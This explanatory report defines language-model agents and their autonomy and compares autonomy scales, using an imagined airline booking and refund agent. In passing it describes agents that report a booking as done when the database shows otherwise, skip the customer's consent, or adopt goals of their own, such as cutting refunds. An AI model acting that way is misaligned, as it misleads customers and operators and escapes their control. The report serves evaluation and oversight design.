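# Defining Autonomy for Language-Model Agents and Evaluating Their Reliability in Bounded Workflows

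## AI agents, tools, memory and repeated runs

A language-model agent is a computer system that works through a task in many steps, with a large language model choosing each step. A large language model is a program, trained on a huge body of text, that produces text in response to text. On its own, such a model can explain an airline's refund rules, but inside an agent it can also find a customer's booking, change it and refund the fare, because the software around it turns part of its output into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes organisations that already use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers' queries.

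An organisation that deploys an agent has to decide how much the agent may do before a person checks its work. Writers disagree about how much independence a system needs to count as an agent, but most of the systems they argue about work by running in a loop.

### The loop and its parts

At the start of each turn of the loop, the scaffold, which is the software around the model, assembles a text containing the agent's instructions, descriptions of the tools it may use and a record of what has happened so far. From this text, the model produces either a message to a person or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run other software. The scaffold runs that software and adds the result to the record, which the model uses in the next turn. Reid and colleagues summarize the loop as planning, acting and observing, and they do not count a system without it as an agent.

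The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, the person leaves, or the scaffold reaches a limit. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* (2024) mentions a maximum number of turns as a common way to keep control.

A tool is a named function with inputs that the model fills in. An airline's cancellation tool, for instance, takes a reservation number. The model has no direct access to the database behind the tool. It writes the tool's name and a reservation number, and the scaffold runs the tool, so a well-formed call with the wrong number can cancel the wrong trip. The design of a tool's inputs can affect how reliably a model uses it. Anthropic found that one of its coding agents made mistakes with file paths after moving to a different folder. The developers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the same model then used it without error.

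Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop the "harness" and the software that adds tools and memory the "scaffold", while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. Under either usage, a test result measures the model and the scaffold together. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) shows how much the model contributes. It ran 14 models in one scaffold on the same 50 airline tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% of them while DeepSeek R1 completed 10%. Newer models have overtaken both, so only the gap between the two scores is of interest.

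Agents have two kinds of memory. The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take in at one time. It holds the instructions, tool descriptions, conversation and tool results, and text that no longer fits has no effect on the model's next choice. Stored memory is information that the scaffold saves elsewhere, such as in a file, and puts back into the context window later. According to the survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, agents still often depend on the context window alone. For long programming jobs, Anthropic has had an agent save notes and files in one session so that the work can continue in the next. An airline agent that starts afresh after each conversation doesn't need stored memory, but it would need some to recall a customer's request for an aisle seat a month later.

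An agent's environment is whatever it can observe or change, which for an airline agent means the booking database and the customer. Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Each complete attempt at a task is a run, which Anthropic calls a "trial". Anthropic also distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

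A single run is weak evidence of an agent's reliability. Language models generate text partly by chance, so an agent may complete a task once and fail the identical task the next time. One success shows that the agent can complete the task, but testers have to repeat the task several times to learn how often the agent succeeds.

### Agents and fixed workflows

Software can also use a language model without letting it decide what happens next. Anthropic calls such a system a workflow. A programmer sets the order of the steps in code, and the model fills in the content of each one. In an agent, the model directs the process itself. For example, an airline could build a refund workflow in which code reads a form, has a model classify the reason for cancelling, looks up the fare, and then issues or declines the refund. If a customer changed the request halfway through, the workflow would have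 no step for handling the change, whereas an agent could look up another booking or ask a question.

In an earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues say that agents handle variety better than systems that follow a set plan, but are often less reliable and harder to interpret. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and advises developers to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results.

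In practice many organisations combine the two. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 working systems for *Measuring Agents in Production* and found structured workflows in 16. One system prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. It always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but the agent decides how to complete each stage. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without constraints, and that team kept it in an isolated test environment. In a separate survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

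These proportions may have shifted. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each design is. Still, Reid and colleagues heard much the same when they consulted industry in mid-2026. Companies whose agents deal with the public limited them to narrow tasks, such as answering queries from a handbook of standard procedures. Where a system had several agents, one typically passed the customer on to a specialist and took no further part.

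### An airline agent handles a request

An imaginary airline agent that looks up bookings, changes them and issues refunds illustrates the parts. Its design follows *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, a set of tests in which a second language model plays the customer. The airline part of the test has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which change the database, and a written policy that it must follow. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) still uses 50 of the airline tasks, in a later version. That version adds a tool for checking a flight's status, according to the tool list printed in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026).

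Suppose a customer writes, "Please move my Boston flight from Friday to Saturday, and cancel the Denver trip I booked yesterday." Both tickets are ordinary economy without travel insurance. Under the *τ-bench* policy, the agent would do roughly the following.

1. It asks for the customer's user number and calls the tool that fetches the profile. A mistyped digit could bring up nothing, or a stranger's account.

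2. It fetches the two reservations. The tool might time out, and the agent might carry on as though it had the answer. It could also confuse the two trips, and every later step would then rest on that mistake.

3. It compares the reservations with the rules. Economy flights can move to another day, although the cheaper "basic economy" ones cannot. The Denver trip is harder. Without insurance, an economy customer can cancel only within 24 hours of booking or if the airline itself has cancelled the flight. The customer booked 20 hours ago, so the refund is due, but the agent has to work this out from two timestamps. The cancellation tool does not check the rule. If the agent gets the sum wrong in the other direction on some other day, the tool will cancel a trip that the policy protects.

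4. It searches for Saturday flights and works out the difference in price. It may pick the wrong flight or quote the wrong amount, and a customer who hears the wrong amount may make a different choice.

5. It describes both changes, asks which card to use for the difference and waits for an explicit yes. An agent that skips this step could still leave the database exactly as it should be, which makes the omission easy to miss.

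6. It calls the tool that changes the flight and then the tool that cancels the trip. Either call could contain a wrong date or payment number.

7. It tells the customer what it has done, adds that the refund will take five to seven business days, and stops. It may stop too early, with Boston changed and Denver forgotten.

Yao and colleagues found errors of these kinds when they read 36 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In 55% of the failures, the agent had given a tool the wrong inputs or given the customer wrong or missing information. In 25%, it had made the wrong decision, usually because it ignored or misunderstood a rule, and in 19% it had completed only part of a compound request. The percentages are a poor guide to what a current airline agent would get wrong, because the runs came from an online shop and the model is old. The categories are still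 useful because each kind of error needs a different fix.

The same researchers also tested how much the written rules mattered by deleting them from the agent's instructions. Success on the shop's tasks fell only slightly, from 61.2% to 56.8%, but success on the airline's tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Common sense was apparently enough for most of the shop tasks that GPT-4o could do, but it can't supply rules such as an airline's baggage allowance for silver members. A fluent and generally competent agent can therefore go wrong at step 3 without any sign of trouble in the conversation.

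### Capability, reliability and autonomy

People who ask whether the airline agent is "good enough" may be asking about its capability, its reliability or its autonomy. Capability is what the agent can achieve, which testers usually report as average success over a set of tasks. Reliability is whether it gets the same result on repeated runs, copes with small changes in conditions, fails predictably and does little damage when it fails. Autonomy is how much it does without a person.

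An average success rate can hide large differences in reliability. Suppose an airline tests two agents on ten equally common kinds of request, and each agent handles 80% of requests correctly. The first always succeeds on eight kinds and always fails on the other two, so the airline can send those two kinds to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. The second fails at random on 20% of requests of every kind. Its chance of handling four similar requests in a row correctly is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and sending certain kinds to staff would not improve it. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects to using average success as the sole measure. It adds that a less capable system can be highly reliable within the range of jobs that suit it.

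A more capable model can also make a working product worse. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had tuned their instructions and scaffolds to one model's behavior. A newer model could stop these from working well, so these teams kept the old model running alongside the new one.

Autonomy is largely a design choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user's involvement, and argue that developers can set it separately from capability. The airline could require a clerk to approve every refund, only refunds above $500, or none, without changing the model, the tools or the rules. It could also install a much stronger model and still require the clerk's approval. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues compare this with employment,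 where a person may be able to do a job and still need a manager's signature. Most evaluations of autonomy nonetheless rely on tests of capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and benchmarks.

Some evidence from actual use suggests that an agent's autonomy can increase without a new model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in the longest sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so the company concluded that better models were probably not the whole explanation. Changes in users' habits may account for part of it. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step, though they also interrupted it more often, according to Digital Watch's summary,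 *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. These durations come only from the longest sessions, so they reveal little about typical use.

The three properties are still related. In Zheng and colleagues' proposed scheme, capability sets an upper limit on the autonomy an organisation may grant. Many of the teams studied by Pan and colleagues deliberately gave up autonomy to get dependable results. The airline's clerk has a similar effect. If she catches half of the agent's wrong refunds, half as many reach customers, but the agent makes as many mistakes as before. An airline that counted only the refunds it had paid out would be measuring the agent and the clerk together, and would learn little about what might happen once the clerk moved to other work.

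## Deciding what counts as an agent and as autonomy

Two suppliers could both offer an airline an "autonomous agent" and mean very different products. One might sell a fixed program that uses a language model to sort refund requests into categories. The other might sell a system that detects cancelled flights and rebooks passengers before they ask. The airline would need different tests and safeguards for each, but its managers could not tell from the label alone which product they were buying.

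The disagreement is much older than language models. In *Intelligent agents*, a survey of early research on software agents, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that asking what an agent is embarrasses agent researchers, just as asking what intelligence is embarrasses AI researchers. They thought the lack of an agreed definition might not matter while people were building useful systems, but they warned that "agent" could become a "noise term".

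The confusion now also affects users. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. They also hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do.

### The main definitions

Wooldridge and Jennings distinguish a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. In the weak notion, an agent is a computer system that operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions. It also exchanges messages with other agents or people, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. These properties don't require learning, lasting memory or a language model. The stronger notion adds that people describe or build the system using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as belief and intention.

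Wooldridge and Jennings apply mental terms to machines cautiously. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people can predict the behaviour of many things by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. Even a light switch can be described as an obliging agent that passes current whenever it believes somebody wants it to. This description is consistent but useless, because anyone who understands the switch has a simpler explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore count a system as an agent when the simplest consistent description of it needs beliefs and desires. A language model would easily meet this criterion, since even its developers can rarely explain a particular refund decision from the numbers inside it.

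Companies that sell agents use shorter definitions. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". This wording does not specify how much independence is enough or mention a language model, so much ordinary software would fit it. OpenAI's *Agents*, a page for developers, narrows the definition by adding tools, "clearly defined guardrails", and a language model that makes decisions.

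Anthropic calls a system a workflow if code controls the order of the steps, and an agent if the model does. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* instead uses "workflow" for the steps that meet the user's goal, so in its usage agents carry out workflows.

Anthropic does not always use its own definition of an agent. For its 2026 study of how people use agents, it counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. The company could not see how its customers had built their systems, but it could analyse individual tool calls, so it could apply this looser definition to the data.

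Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line at all. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between
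- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A search engine leaves the user to type queries, choose papers and take notes, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. The researchers chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but they insist that using it does not shift responsibility away from people.

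In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) requires an agent to have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a record of the state of its environment that influences its decisions. Bent grades systems that meet these requirements as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (keeping track of things over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies as an agent. It reaches the intermediate grade for autonomy and, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, for temporal coherence, but it scores lower on the other three dimensions.

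Bent does not apply the three requirements consistently. The paper excludes static expert systems, older programs that follow written rules, partly because they do not learn. But learning is not one of the requirements, and the vacuum cleaner does not improve with experience either.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, profile AI agents on four properties, each graded from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity is how far the agent can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on the first three properties but 2 on generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) with tools scores 3 on autonomy, efficacy and generality and 4 on goal complexity.

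The efficacy score depends on how much the agent can change and on where it acts. The same degree of control scores lowest in a simulation, higher in a "mediated" environment, where people must carry out the agent's proposals, and highest in the physical world. The airline's booking database fits none of these categories, because it is real but not physical, and the agent can cancel a seat without a person carrying out the change. The same problem arises with Claude, whose environment Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe as mainly mediated even though Claude can act more directly by calling other software. Anyone using their profile for a customer-service agent would need to add a category for live digital systems.

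### Four meanings of autonomy

Writers also disagree about how autonomy relates to agency. Wooldridge and Jennings, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, treat autonomy as one component of agency. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) separates the two, using "agency" for pursuing an objective by manipulating an environment and "autonomy" for freedom to act without full human supervision. Chan and colleagues also separate them, arguing that many factory robots have autonomy without agency because they work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. Writers disagree partly because "autonomy" has at least four meanings.

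Autonomy most often means acting without supervision. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, define an autonomous agent as one that completes tasks "without human intervention", although one of their examples is a programming assistant that still needs some input from a developer. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, a framework for classifying AI systems, grade human intervention and human oversight separately. The distinction is useful because a clerk may watch every refund a system issues without ever having to step in. A system needs no intelligence to be autonomous in this sense. Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, concede that even an alarm clock technically falls in the upper levels of their scheme, because it needs nothing from its owner once it is set.

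Autonomy can also mean choosing how to reach a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use this sense when they describe agents that work out a sequence of actions without step-by-step guidance. This is distinct from acting without supervision. A fixed refund script may run unsupervised all night without making any choices, while an airline agent that needs a clerk's approval for every refund still decides which bookings to look up and what to ask the customer.

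In a more demanding sense, autonomy means that the agent chooses its own goals. Luck and d'Inverno, whose theory Kugele and colleagues summarise, reserve "autonomous" for agents whose goals arise from their own motivations. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) accepts any goals in its working definition but notes that stronger definitions require goals that belong in some way to the agent. Commercial agents are usually meant to lack this kind of autonomy. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) calls a system an "agent-for" if it serves a purpose that matters to somebody else.

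Choosing a subgoal does not count as choosing a goal in this sense. The airline agent chooses a means to the customer's end when it decides to search for Saturday flights, but it would be choosing a goal if it decided by itself to reduce the number of refunds the airline pays. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would record choosing a goal under goal complexity, whose top level includes generating goals, whereas Luck and d'Inverno treat it as close to what defines autonomy. Two assessors, one following each account, could therefore agree on everything the agent does and still disagree about how autonomous it is.

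The last meaning of autonomy comes from philosophy and is governing oneself by one's own reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a view, associated with the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor, that the highest kind of agency requires an ability to reflect on one's own desires. For example, a person can notice that she eats when she is anxious, disapprove of the habit and adopt a rule against it. Isaiah Berlin's idea of positive freedom is similar. He described a wish to be one's own master, moved by one's own reasons and purposes. This requires more than the capacity to pursue goals without assistance, which is how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise positive freedom. A program that picked its goals at random would choose them without anyone's help but would not govern itself in Berlin's sense.

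Whether an agent needs a trigger to act does not determine whether it governs itself. A doctor who acts only when a patient arrives can still act for reasons she endorses, and a program that starts itself every hour may be following a schedule somebody else wrote. Autonomy scores can hide this difference. In Anthropic's usage study, Claude rated the autonomy of tool calls from 1 to 10, and routine "heartbeat" checks on whether a system was working averaged 8.0, among the highest scores reported. The rating reflects how little human direction the checks involve.

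*Defining AI Agents* reproduces a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that deals more directly with what triggers a system to act. The scale runs from systems that act only when prompted to systems that sustain self-directed activity across contexts. But it measures initiative, and a system can show a lot of initiative without ever questioning its goals.

On Frankfurt's view, what matters is whether the agent can assess its goals and change which of them it acts on. A language-model agent can write that a manager's instruction conflicts with the refund policy, and then decline to follow it. This looks something like self-government, but the written objection is weak evidence that the agent holds the policy's standard as its own. The standard came from the airline, though that can't be decisive, since people learn their standards from others too. An agent can be autonomous in every sense that matters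 to an airline without this question being settled, and the engineering definitions leave it open. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require humanlike mental states, and Porter and colleagues make no assumption about moral autonomy.

### The definitions applied to four systems

Four systems show where the definitions differ. A thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a set temperature. The refund script is the fixed refund workflow from the previous section, in which the model only classifies the customer's reason for cancelling. A coding agent receives a request to fix a fault, then reads files, edits them and runs tests until it stops. A self-starting agent keeps notes from week to week, checks for cancelled flights every hour and rebooks passengers without waiting for a request.

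None of the authors judged all four systems, so the verdicts in the table come from applying their wording.

| Definition | Thermostat | Refund script | Coding agent | Self-starting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, short definition | Yes, if taken literally | Yes, if taken literally | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, developer guide | No | No | Yes | Yes |
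| Anthropic, usage study | No | Depends on what counts as a tool | Yes | Yes |
| Bent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Little agency | Little agency | More agency | Most agency |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | One simple goal, one task | Simple goal, narrow range | Complex goals, some autonomy | Complex goals, more autonomy |

The definitions differ most on the thermostat. It senses the room and acts on it, which is enough for the broad definition in Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, and it does a job on its owner's behalf. It fails Bent's test because it has a fixed target and does not plan. It fails Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion because it exchanges no messages and takes no initiative. Yet it may work for years without supervision, so it has a lot of autonomy in the most common sense of the word.

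The refund script is a more important case for the airline. Anthropic's developer guide and Bent's requirements both exclude it because the model doesn't decide what happens next. It may still need as much attention as an agent, since a system can do serious damage without being one. If the model misreads one common reason for cancelling, the script could pay thousands of wrong refunds before anybody notices, while a coding agent in an isolated test folder could do very little harm.

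The coding agent meets all the yes-or-no definitions, although two of them need some interpretation. Wooldridge and Jennings require initiative, and this agent waits for a request, so it shows initiative only in how it does the job. Bent requires awareness of the environment to persist "between interactions". An agent that keeps no memory between sessions meets this requirement if an interaction is a single turn of the loop, but may not if it is a whole session.

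The self-starting agent also qualifies under every yes-or-no definition, so those definitions don't distinguish it from the coding agent. That is a serious gap for an organisation deciding what to test and whom to put on duty, because the self-starting agent can act at three in the morning, when no customer is there to object, and a mistake in its notes can affect its work for weeks. Graded accounts can record at least part of this difference. Bent's temporal coherence covers lasting memory, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat memory as something that raises goal complexity, so their profile would show the effect without identifying memory as the cause.

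### Profiles and the danger of diluting the word

Such differences are the reason for using a profile. Porter and colleagues argue that a single scale reduces unlike characteristics to one number. They also say such scales lack detail, citing the car industry's use of labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to avoid regulatory uncertainty over how to define Level 3. A profile can also record a change in how an organisation uses a model. If the airline gave a read-only agent the tool that pays refunds, the agent's efficacy would rise even though the model stayed the same.

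Profiles have drawbacks. If agency is a matter of degree, a thermostat has a little of it, and a supplier can call almost any product "agentic" without making a strictly false claim. Product descriptions are already loose. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) cites one that describes agents as something that uses artificial intelligence, which could include a simple chatbot. Bent partly blames the spread of graded usage for diluting the word "agent", since people began to use "agent" and "agentic" interchangeably. Profiles can also become too detailed to use easily. Porter and colleagues grade eight dimensions at six levels each, which allows about 1.7 million profiles.

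Bent responds by using both a minimum and a profile. A system must meet the minimum to count as an agent, and the profile describes only the systems that do. A thermostat doesn't meet the minimum, so it isn't an agent even to a slight degree. This seems right in principle, but the minimum is only as clear as its wording. Bent accepts that a language model with tools is a borderline case whose classification depends on how it is built, and that researchers still need measurable standards for each grade.

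*Defining AI Agents*, which Bent wrote with Mia Lassiter a year later, groups existing measures under the five dimensions. It puts consistency between runs under environmental interaction, the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence under learning and adaptation, and the severity of harm under autonomy. Reliability is not a separate dimension, so an agent could earn an advanced grade on several dimensions while making frequent mistakes. The airline would still have to measure the agent's reliability separately.

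### A checklist for a usable definition

For practical purposes, the airline can leave the general dispute open and describe its own system precisely. The description should answer five questions.

1. Who acts, and for whom? The answer should name the model and the scaffold, since changing either can change the profile. It should also name whoever the agent serves. OpenAI's phrase "on behalf of users" is ambiguous here, because the customer uses the agent but the airline sets its rules.

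2. On what does it act? Kugele and colleagues argue that autonomy belongs to individual functions, because a car can drive itself while its passengers still choose the radio station. The airline should therefore list looking up bookings, changing flights and paying refunds separately.

3. For how long does it act? The answer should cover what starts a run, what ends it and what the agent remembers afterwards. The basic airline agent starts when a customer writes, stops when the conversation ends and remembers nothing. A version that wakes every hour and keeps notes needs a new description, even if the model is the same.

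4. With what permission does it act? The agent may have a tool that can refund any fare, but the airline might let it pay only up to $500 without asking.

5. Who may intervene, and when? The customer can refuse a proposed change, a clerk can reject a refund above the limit before the agent pays it, and a supervisor can stop the agent altogether. If a clerk only reads the records the next morning, the airline has oversight but no way to prevent that day's mistakes.

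## Assigning an agent a level of autonomy

Agents are hard to compare using detailed descriptions. Numbered levels of autonomy make this easier, and researchers have proposed many scales for assigning them.

Most of these scales borrow from older work on automation. In aviation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens developed a ten-level scale for systems in which people and machines work closely together, according to VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents*. The car industry uses six levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise. At level 0 a person does all the driving, and at level 1 the car has one automated aid. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. A level 3 car can do all the driving in certain conditions if the driver is ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver in those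 conditions, and a level 5 car needs no driver in any conditions.

The SAE levels specify what the driver still has to do, which matters in deciding who pays for a crash. *Levels of Autonomy: Liability in the age of AI Agents* proposes a similar scale for AI agents for the same reason. But agents are harder to grade than cars because driving is one job with familiar parts, while an airline's AI agent may look up bookings, change flights and pay refunds, each under different rules.

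### Four current scales

Three of the current scales have numbered levels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades an agent by the role its user plays. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels and grade an agent by how much of its work it does unsupervised. They call the person or group directing the agent its "principal". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade an AI by the role it takes in the work. The table lists the three scales in that order, but levels in the same row do not represent the same amount of autonomy.

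| Level | Role of the user | Tasks done alone | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not on this scale | None; the system acts only as its principal dictates | No AI; a person does everything |
| 1 | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help | A single task | Tool: automates routine parts of a job that a person controls |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control at any time | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it |
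| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and does the work | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Collaborator: works with a person as an equal |
| 4 | Approver: steps in only when the agent is blocked or needs a consequential action signed off | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Expert: leads the work while a person gives guidance or does subtasks |
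| 5 | Observer: can read the logs and switch the agent off | All tasks, without oversight | Agent: fully autonomous |

The two scales based on roles use the same words, but for the person's role in one and the AI system's role in the other. A "consultant" is a person at Feng and colleagues' level 3 but an AI system at Morris and colleagues' level 2. Morris and colleagues also reserve the word "agent" for level 5, which is full autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* points out that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

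Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with an agent that helps a user research the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2 the user and agent divide the work. At level 3 the agent does the research but consults the user about which areas to explore and what the report should contain. At level 4 it chooses a format for the report and asks the user only to confirm it. At level 5 it delivers a finished report, and the user can intervene only with an emergency off-switch. A product's name does not reliably indicate its level. For example, Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's web-browsing product Operator at level 2, where the user is a collaborator.

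The fourth scale comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) grades "action autonomy", which depends on what has to happen before a system acts on its own output:

- no-action autonomy: the system makes a recommendation, and a person decides whether to use it
- low-action autonomy: the system acts if a person agrees
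- medium-action autonomy: the system acts unless a person vetoes the action
- high-action autonomy: the system acts without human involvement

The OECD traces this scale to aviation research from 1987. It uses the same four levels in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*.

### Grading the airline agent

Suppose the airline agent can refund up to $100 on its own and must ask a clerk to approve anything larger. As before, it needs the customer's explicit yes before it changes a booking or pays a refund.

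Anyone grading this agent has to decide whether to base the grade on the customer's role or the clerk's. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer, but the airline probably cares more about what its clerk has to do. The table applies the wording of each scale to both.

| Scale | Grade if the clerk counts | Grade if the customer counts |
|---|---|---|
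| Role of the user | 4, approver | 4 for a simple refund, 3 if the agent asks about preferences |
| Tasks done alone | 3 or 4 | 3 |
| Role of the AI | 4, expert | 2, consultant |
| Action autonomy | High up to $100, low above it | Low for every refund |

The two highest numbers in the clerk's column match only by coincidence. The agent gets a 4 on the first scale because the clerk only approves large refunds, and a 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale because the agent leads the conversation while the clerk performs one subtask.

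Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale gives a less certain result. The agent fits level 3 if the clerk's approval counts as input on a critical decision, or level 4 if "refunds up to $100" counts as the set of circumstances in which the agent works alone. The level also depends on the airline's prices. At an airline where most refunds exceed $100, the agent would handle fewer than half of them alone and might drop to level 2, while the same agent at a budget airline would stay at level 3. Counting each kind of booking lookup as a separate task could also raise the share of tasks the agent does alone.

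The ratings differ most for refunds above $100, which wait for a clerk's approval. In handling these, the agent is at the second-highest of Feng and colleagues' five levels but the second-lowest of the OECD's four. Feng and colleagues' levels depend on how much of the whole job the user has to do, and one approval at the end is very little. The OECD's levels depend only on whether the action waits for consent, as it does here. Feng and colleagues' scale is therefore better for estimating how much staff time the agent would save an airline, while the OECD's is better for finding out whether a large refund can leave the airline's account without a clerk's agreement.

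The customer's column is useful for mistakes that would hurt the customer but misleading for mistakes that benefit her. She has good reason to object if the agent is about to book the wrong flight, but little reason to refuse a refund she isn't owed. Her approval makes every refund "low" autonomy on the OECD's scale, but it doesn't prevent the agent from giving refunds the airline doesn't owe.

Even when the clerk is the only person considered, the agent's level of autonomy varies by action. It has high action autonomy when looking up bookings and paying small refunds, but low action autonomy when paying large refunds. If the airline added a ten-minute delay in which a clerk could cancel a small refund, the agent's action autonomy for small refunds would drop to medium.

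An agent can be given a single grade by taking its lowest. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) uses this rule for research agents, so an agent at level 3 in running experiments but level 2 in reasoning counts as level 2. The rule makes sense for abilities because it stops developers from advertising an agent by its best feature. It works badly for permissions, since the airline agent would be graded "low" because of its large refunds, even though 10,000 small refunds could cost up to $1 million without a clerk seeing any of them.

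A single grade can also hide an assumption about how people use the system. An OECD presentation (2022) gives a credit-scoring system medium action autonomy. The OECD's framework describes the same system as a recommendation engine that helps assess whether a loan applicant is creditworthy. If bank staff may ignore the score, the definitions suggest no-action autonomy. "Medium" fits only if the bank acts on the score unless an employee stops it. When the airline lists its agent's actions separately, it should therefore give each one a level and name the person and the condition that the level depends on.

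### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues use their research example to support the claim that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same at all five levels, and only the user's part in the work changes. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, Morris and colleagues similarly think greater capability makes new ways of working with AI possible but doesn't determine which one people should choose.

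Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval while keeping the same model.

A critic could reply that a weak agent left alone is autonomous only in name. Suppose the airline installed a poor model, removed the clerk and let the agent pay any refund. Staff could then only watch the agent or switch it off, so from the airline's side it would be at Feng and colleagues' level 5, even if it got stuck in most conversations and customers had to telephone the airline.

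Some other scales include competence in their levels. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) grades laboratory systems and requires them to demonstrate autonomy through authority to act, feedback, recovery and constraints, so a plan written by a language model isn't enough for the highest level. Mirsky's six-level scale, which *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes, similarly requires a level 3 agent to recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* puts the agents in its study at level 2. They sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners.

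An organisation should record what an agent is allowed to do without a person separately from how much it can do well without one. An agent's authority matters for deciding on safeguards even when the agent is incompetent. A weak agent with permission to issue refunds can issue the wrong ones for hours, and calling it autonomous in name only would make that danger easier to overlook.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording does not distinguish ability from permission. Their level 3 system "can perform the majority of tasks independently", which could mean either.

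Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability in principle, but the measurement they propose makes an agent's autonomy level depend on its capability. In their "assisted evaluation," testers first run the agent without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a person gives it more help in each round, starting with approvals and then adding advice, until it reaches that rate, and the help it needed determines its level.

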